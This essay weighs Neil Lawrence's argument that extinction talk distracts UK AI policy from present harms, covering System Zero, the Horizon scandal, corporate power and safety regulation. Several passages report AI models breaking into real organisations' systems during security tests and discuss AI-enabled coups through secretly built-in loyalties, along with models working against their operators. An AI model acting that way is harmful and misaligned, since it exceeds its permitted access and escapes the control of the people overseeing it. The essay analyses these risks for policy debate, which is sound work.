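The Lords committee that heard from Lawrence was also receptive to his warning. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it concluded in early 2024 that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, but thought it less likely than cyberattacks or disinformation.

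The two big Acts may be weak evidence against Lawrence, because both bills were already before Parliament when the extinction statement came out, and bills that far along tend to pass. Distraction would be more likely to affect work that depended on officials' continued interest, or laws not yet drafted. The measures that did worst fit this description. Lawrence told the Lords that he had seen nothing for two years on the national data strategy, which covered data intermediaries, and was worried that it had stalled.

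But the delay began two years before September 2023, well before ChatGPT and the May statement, so extinction talk can't have started it. An earlier version of the data law then had not passed when Sunak called the 2024 election. Laws that nobody drafted can't be counted, so this version of the claim is hard to refute, but Lawrence also has no evidence for it.

### Money and staff

Lawrence gave the Lords the best reason to doubt that money was the problem. He said the taskforce's £100 million was spread over five years, and compared it with the roughly £7 billion a year that went to UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. At £20 million a year, the taskforce's funding was equal to about 0.3% of that budget. "This is not a lot of money", he said, and it made him nervous that so small an investment was getting so much attention. He also mentioned two £30 million research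 hubs, one for trustworthy autonomous systems and one for responsible AI, whose combined funding was more than half the size of the taskforce's.

Whether the taskforce had more money than regulators depends on which spending one counts. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, expected to spend £169 million by spring 2025 on preparing for the new rules and bringing them in. That is more than the taskforce's whole budget, for one regulator and one law, but most of the work has little to do with AI. The £10 million for regulators in February 2024 was specifically for handling AI, and the taskforce had ten times as much. Someone who thinks the damage from AI comes from its use by banks, hospitals and employers could fairly call that lopsided.

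It would still be wrong to count the £100 million as spending on extinction risk, because much of what the taskforce planned to do would be worth paying for even if superintelligence were impossible. When the peers asked Hogarth what the taskforce was for, he talked about cyberattacks and biological weapons. His example was the WannaCry attack, which disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and did £90 million of damage. He also wanted to use AI to improve public services once the security work was under way.

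Lawrence has a better case on staff and access. Baroness Harding pointed out that the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth said that more members would follow, but he also defended starting with national security: "If you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing." That was sensible management, but it relies on the same point as the distraction claim, that government attention is limited and somebody has to choose where it goes.

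Within about three months of Lawrence's letter, the two advisory bodies he sat on had lost their role, while a taskforce that worked on frontier AI had the prime minister's backing. This is the strongest evidence for his view, but it isn't proof. The Blair Institute wanted the council gone as part of a plan to make government quicker and more expert, and ministers could have accepted that reasoning without considering extinction. Lawrence also had a personal stake, since the work he thought the government was neglecting included his own.

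In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. This explicitly excluded a present harm, but ministers explained the decision in terms of crime and national security. Extinction had little to do with it, so the decision doesn't support the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

### Is it a distraction if the danger is real?

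In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the distraction claim into a proper argument. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for the future too. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

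They find most of the links weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, for example, but ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the fear. Executives already had power before they were asked about extinction, and industries such as tobacco and energy usually play down the dangers of their products. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction distracted from present harms.

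Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that talk of extinction could cause *some* distraction, because priorities can conflict. Someone worried about present harms might think it urgent to remove biased or abusive material from training data, for instance, while someone worried about a machine takeover might think it useless. The paper's evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew also doesn't rule out that it would have grown faster without talk of extinction.

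In July 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning who signed the May statement, replied to people who had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he says that nobody would ask climate campaigners to keep quiet for fear of harming the discussion of child labour, or to stop discussing the long-term effects of climate change for the sake of adapting to it now.

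The comparison with child labour doesn't work very well for Britain in 2023. Climate change and child labour have separate experts and campaigners, and usually separate ministries. Bias in algorithms and loss of control over AI both went to one new department that was short of people who understood either. Adapting to climate change and preventing it are a closer match, and they compete, since a government can't spend the same money on both sea walls and cutting emissions. The best answer to Bengio is therefore that a small department can't work on all the issues a democracy can discuss at once.

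Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, offers a different defence of the Bletchley summit in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*. He says the alternative was no event at all, rather than a better one. If he is right, the summit did not displace one on bias or privacy, though it may still have taken officials' time away from those issues.

Bengio's other argument is harder to answer. He says he would see the point of keeping quiet if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. Without one, the stakes justify some attention even at a low probability, especially since laws and treaties take years. To call that attention a distraction, Lawrence has to show that extinction deserved less attention than it got, not only that it drew attention from other problems. A government that moves staff from a smaller problem to a larger one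 has not been distracted. Lawrence can argue that extinction got too much attention because he thinks superintelligence is a confused idea, but his political objection then depends on his technical ones and shares their weaknesses.

The two sides also want some of the same things. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, said in The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* that attention to frontier AI "must not detract" from work on bias, fairness and privacy. Bengio thinks both camps should unite behind regulation, since the technology lobby has weakened laws that would have helped them both. Mittelstadt had criticised the choice of topics at Bletchley, but he and Wachter have since argued in *Expert Comment* (2026) that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more from them than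 promises of economic growth.

Lawrence's own proposals leave room for checking what new AI models can do before their release. The White Paper he supported relied on central government to watch for "emergent issues" that no single regulator would catch. One such issue is AI models breaking into real organisations during tests, as several did in 2026. Checking models' abilities before release is one way to watch for issues like this.

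## Concentrated power and delegated decisions as the danger he sees

Lawrence describes dangers from AI that don't require superintelligence. In his account, companies use data to steer people without their noticing, and institutions let software make decisions that nobody can properly answer for. A few firms own most of the systems involved, and governments take much of their advice on AI from them.

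### System Zero

System Zero is Lawrence's name for data-driven algorithms that steer people beneath their conscious awareness. He first wrote about it in a 2015 blog post, according to his teaching notes *The New World*, and developed the idea in his 2017 paper on the embodiment factor. The name builds on the distinction many psychologists make between System 1 thinking, which is fast and unconscious, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and conscious. Jonathan Haidt compares the two to an elephant and a rider who plans the day but can't stop the elephant wandering off, and Lawrence places System Zero underneath the elephant.

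A platform company records what people see and what they do next, so it can predict what they are likely to click without knowing why. It then tests variations on millions of users, keeps whichever gets more clicks, and repeats. People who choose quickly tend to pick friends and articles that agree with them, so the platform supplies more of those. They end up in groups where a false story can go unquestioned, though nobody planned that. Lawrence describes the result as a system aligned with what we want but not with what we aspire to.

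He presents this as an alternative to Bostrom's worry. The paper describes a widespread fear of a *sentient* machine with the wrong goals, citing *Superintelligence*, and concludes that people should fear non-sentient intelligence instead. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require sentience, because a machine that plans well has a reason to gather resources whether or not it feels anything. System Zero is a reasonable small-scale example of Bostrom's problem, since it pursues a crude target very effectively and damages whatever the target leaves out. The two men disagree mainly about how capable such a system could become.

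It's less clear how much System Zero changes what people think. One of Lawrence's examples is Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, retells it in its summary of his book. Mark Zuckerberg called it a "crazy idea" that Facebook had helped elect Donald Trump. The company later found that 126 million Americans may have seen material from a Russian government operation on its site, but that figure doesn't measure how many were persuaded.

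Experiments on feeds have found smaller effects than the theory might suggest. Around the 2020 election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of one ranked by an algorithm. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms but showed no detectable change in political polarisation after three months. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect on X, where increasing or reducing the hostile political content people saw for ten days shifted their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So there is good evidence that algorithms hold people's attention, but mixed evidence that they change people's politics. Neither experiment could measure what ten or fifteen years of such feeds do to a society.

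In 2017 Lawrence wanted the public to understand that privacy protects freedom, and he wanted researchers to learn enough about human biases to build machines that respect them. He also proposed giving machines a "sentient aspect" so that they could explain their decisions in terms people understand. Chatbots now explain their answers fluently, but the explanations may not match how the answers were produced. By the time of the book, Lawrence was asking how to stop a machine that understands us well from manipulating us, which many people who worry about superintelligence also ask.

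### Who can answer for a decision

In *The Atomic Human*, Lawrence argues that human vulnerability is the thing machines can't take over. People have short lives and limited attention, so choosing to spend part of a life on a cause or a company means something. If they choose badly, others can hold it against them, and they can lose their reputation, livelihood or freedom. A machine has none of these to lose, so it can't take responsibility for a decision, even if it decides better than a person would. He told Hg that for the same reason he doubts machines have agency in the sense many philosophers use.

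Lawrence gave an example from his own work. When he plans software with Cursor, an AI coding tool, it lists "AI Assistants" as the author at the top of the plan. He won't accept this, although the tool writes most of the code, because he is the one who has to answer for any mistakes. This hardly matters for research code, but he thinks it matters a great deal for legal, medical and financial decisions, and he credits Europe's data protection law with aiming to keep a human behind such decisions.

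In *Law and the Atomic Human*, his notes for a March 2024 talk to law students, he compares the use of AI in such decisions to trial by ordeal. A Babylonian tablet more than 3,200 years old records a dispute over a borrowed ox. The borrower said the ox had died and the owner's servant had thrown its body to a dog. The king couldn't tell who was lying, so he left the verdict to the river, which one of them would have to enter. Lawrence thinks people who can't face a hard judgement now leave it to a computer in the same way, replacing human error with machine error.

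His modern example is the Post Office Horizon scandal. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to British post offices from 1999, reported shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran its branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of them. Lawrence explains the failure with Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt", which means having built something you can't explain. Engineers divide a large system into parts and give each part to a separate team, so no one understands the whole. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters had little chance of finding any.

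Lawrence expects much more of this. The Spectator Australia's *AI is both liberating and enslaving us* (2024), a review of his book, quotes him saying we are "sowing the seed for 10,000 Horizon scandals", because AI lets people at every level write bad programs.

Horizon shows the harm that comes from trusting software too much, but it is an awkward example of what accountability can do. It wasn't AI, and humans were behind every prosecution. Economics Observatory notes that investigators, lawyers and judges all treated its output as infallible. These were professionals with reputations to lose. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon's reliability and had failed to disclose them properly. Having something to lose can make people careful, but it also gives them a reason to hide their mistakes.

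The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car raises a similar problem. The Spectator Australia's review recounts how in 2018 a test car in Arizona hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road, while the woman in the driver's seat was watching a talent show on her phone. Lawrence argues that a human driver, unsure what was ahead, would have slowed down. The woman was there to take responsibility, but keeping a human in charge can just mean having someone to blame. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which was testing the car.

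For accountability, the person with something to lose must therefore also understand the system well enough to question it, and outsiders must be able to check it. Lawrence partly agrees. In *The Open Society and its AI* (2024), he argues that Fujitsu could never have kept up its claims about Horizon if the software had been open source, and that professionals need systems they can interrogate. Open code would have helped defence experts find faults, but they would also have needed records of what happened in the particular branch.

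The larger problem with Lawrence's argument is that a machine doesn't need to be accountable to have power over people. He told Hg that the idea of a computer taking everything over is "simply absurd", because so much of human society rests on shared vulnerability. But Horizon had no agency, and people still went to prison because of its output. If fear of loss keeps powerful people in check, a capable machine with nothing to lose is *more* worrying, because threats and disgrace won't restrain it.

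### The new guilds

Lawrence has worried about who owns these systems for as long as he has written about System Zero. In his Guardian article *Beware the rise of the digital oligarchy*, he recalled the Bank of St George, which grew so rich that it governed many of Genoa's possessions on the republic's behalf. He thought accumulated data was creating a kind of power similar to the one the bank had gained from accumulated capital, and he called for people to have rights over who can use their data.

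Lawrence later added an argument about institutions, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper thought that open societies solve their problems bit by bit, through professions such as law, accountancy and the civil service. These professions used to control the written record, but software now does much of that work, so Lawrence calls software engineers the modern scribes and the big technology companies their guilds. He thinks the companies have weakened the institutions that could have corrected them, and calls the threat "information totalitarianism".

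This is why he objects when people blame AI for the power of technology companies. In an interview with Teixeira (2025) for the Portuguese magazine *Visão*, he said the companies had built that power through ordinary digital systems, long before the current AI boom. He compared their relationship with the US government to that between the East India Company and the British state, which were formally separate but closely entangled. He also said it suits the companies to use fears about AI to distract people from laws meant to limit their power, such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

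On 14 April 2026 he took the argument to Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, whose chair asked him how the global AI race looked and where Britain stood in it (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He objected to the word "race" because it implies one winner and leads the country to work on problems that aren't its own. He thought ministers and businesses were grabbing at simple, confident stories, and he compared the mood since ChatGPT to Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, in which frightened people seize on a reluctant stranger as their prophet.

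He blamed this partly on the advice reaching the technology department, which he said was dominated by people with something to supply, such as infrastructure. He also said that the government kept announcing deals with large American companies. He added that these businesses are "not evil" but have different incentives, and suggested that people who talk about aligning AI with human values should also ask whether corporations are aligned with citizens' interests. Wendy Hall, giving evidence beside him, pointed out that the government no longer had an AI Council to give it independent advice.

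His main example was planning. Officers at South Cambridgeshire District Council had already set up their own AI clubs when researchers from Cambridge and Liverpool began helping them build planning tools. Four months later, he said, there were big announcements that Google was going to solve planning across the country. He put the cost of the local project at "what, £20,000?" and said he had received an email that day asking what the Google news meant for the project.

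The figure was offhand and probably leaves out much of the academics' time. Even so, England has a little over 300 local planning authorities, and £20,000 for each would total £6 million to £7 million, which is small for a national programme. Lawrence didn't say how much faster or better the council now handles applications, or how Google's system compares. A council with enthusiastic staff and a leading university nearby may also be a poor guide to other councils.

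Two weeks later, Lawrence (2026), in *AI Policy's Missing Half*, turned his evidence into a programme. He argued that because suppliers give most of the advice, they also shape the list of options that ministers see. Britain has a policy for supplying AI and needs one for using it. He wanted the government to:

- use the competition regulator's existing powers to keep markets open to smaller firms
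- buy from British suppliers, so that new companies can find a first customer
- help small businesses, councils, hospitals and schools to adapt AI for themselves, and train managers to do it well
- support open-source software, and reward universities for local work as well as for famous papers

He thinks this has become easier because much recent progress comes from combining existing models, which costs far less than training new ones. He also has a stake in it, since his university programme works with councils and Trent AI could benefit from a policy favouring smaller suppliers.

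Some independent evidence supports his worry about the competition regulator. In January 2025, after pressing regulators to do more for economic growth, ministers replaced its chair on an interim basis with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Lawrence told the committee that it would be "disastrous" to equate supporting innovation with supporting big technology companies. But Lawrence also worked for Amazon, so Gurr's background alone can't show whether he favours those companies.

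### Is AGI a sales pitch?

Lawrence complains that technology chief executives talk up superintelligence to protect their businesses, and he also objects to the effect on everyone else. He told Hg that a small firm hears that its work today is irrelevant and the technology too complex for it to understand. Others also suspect the industry's motives. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article for Prospect, Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Hall told the committee that companies "cry wolf all the time". Her example was Anthropic, which had just said that its new Mythos model was too dangerous to release, much as OpenAI had said of an early GPT model in 2019.

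This plausibly explains why executives promise AGI, since a company that needs investors to pay for enormous data centres benefits if they believe it is about to automate most work. It explains warnings about extinction less well, because those give governments a reason to restrict the product. Hall's example is also less convincing now, because a later model in the same series, Mythos 5, was among those that broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises.

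Commercial interest can also lead people to play down the risk. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most advanced AI runs on, was in dispute with Geoffrey Hinton over Hinton's warnings. Hinton is one of the founders of modern machine learning and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Huang has far more to lose from a slowdown than Hinton has to gain from one. Bengio and MIRI don't sell AI models either, and Bostrom published his book before OpenAI existed. Lawrence's suspicion is a reason to discount what executives say about their own products, but not a reason to discount the same argument from someone with nothing to sell.

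### When concentrated power is the existential risk

Some researchers who worry about existential risk now describe dangers very similar to those Lawrence sees. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no machine attempts a takeover. They say economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI does these jobs more cheaply, those institutions have less reason to look after anyone. The effects also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to change laws and public opinion. Even if people kept the vote, it might change very little.

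System Zero fits easily into that account, as an early case of machines shaping culture for ends nobody chose. Lawrence would reject the next step, having told Hg that a future with no jobs is absurd because human attention will always be scarce and people will always be interested in other people. That may well keep musicians and footballers in work, but it offers less protection to people whose influence depends on an employer or a government needing their labour.

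*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes a faster way for power to become concentrated. Anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. Advanced AI could replace them. The danger would be greatest if leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves, if someone secretly built such loyalty into systems that others rely on, or if a small group had sole access to the most powerful models. Lawrence's point about accountability helps explain why this is frightening, since a machine that fires on a crowd won't have to face a court or a family afterwards, as a soldier might.

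By the usual definition, a permanent loss of political control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. So Lawrence is wrong to treat concentrated power as an alternative to existential risk, though he was right to worry about it early. Unlike his, Kulveit's and Davidson's scenarios depend on AI becoming good enough to replace most people, which Lawrence doubts.

### Do safety rules help the largest firms?

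Safety rules that strengthened the biggest companies would worsen the danger of concentrated power while guarding against another. Jeremy Howard's 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* made this argument about proposals to regulate the most advanced models, and noted that many of the people who wrote one such proposal had connections to OpenAI or Google. Howard's main concern was access to the raw models. If only a few approved companies had it, they would know far more about what the models can do than anyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them.

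Rules can favour large firms by accident. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied websites just after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. The sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15%, and because they tended to drop the smaller ones, the market became about 17% more concentrated. The result is uncomfortable for Lawrence, who likes that law and wants stronger data rights.

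Recent AI safety laws are meant to avoid the problem by applying only to large developers. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for a council is far below both thresholds.

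The industry's lobbying doesn't suggest that it expects to benefit from such rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licences for powerful models in 2023, but in 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". That August, investors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. The rules would bind Anthropic too, although a cynic could say it hopes they will burden its rivals.

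The laws are too new for anyone to know how they have affected competition. Howard's worry about access also still applies, because a revenue threshold doesn't let outsiders examine the models. Requiring companies to give independent testers access would address this worry more directly than having no safety rules.

### If a model acted against its operators

Lawrence designed his remedies for companies that abuse their power and institutions that trust software too much. These remedies would do less about a model that worked against the people running it. Competition law can stop one company from dominating a market, but it doesn't make any company's model safer, and rivals in a hurry may test their models less. Data rights limit what a model can learn about people, which would make it harder for the model to manipulate them but wouldn't stop it from breaking into a computer.

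Local adoption could help a country cope when a model fails or has to be shut down, provided its hospitals and councils understand their own systems and don't all depend on one supplier. But it would also mean many more places running powerful software, often without a security team. Lawrence told the committee that directing groups of AI agents is now so easy that "an 11-year-old can do this", and acknowledged that such systems bring risks. Hall responded that Britain needs an industry to test AI products before their release.

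Procurement is the most promising of his remedies here because public buyers could make that testing a condition of purchase. A health service, for example, could refuse any system whose maker won't let outsiders check how it behaves under pressure. But this wouldn't prevent a model from causing harm before anyone bought it, which could happen during the developer's own tests.
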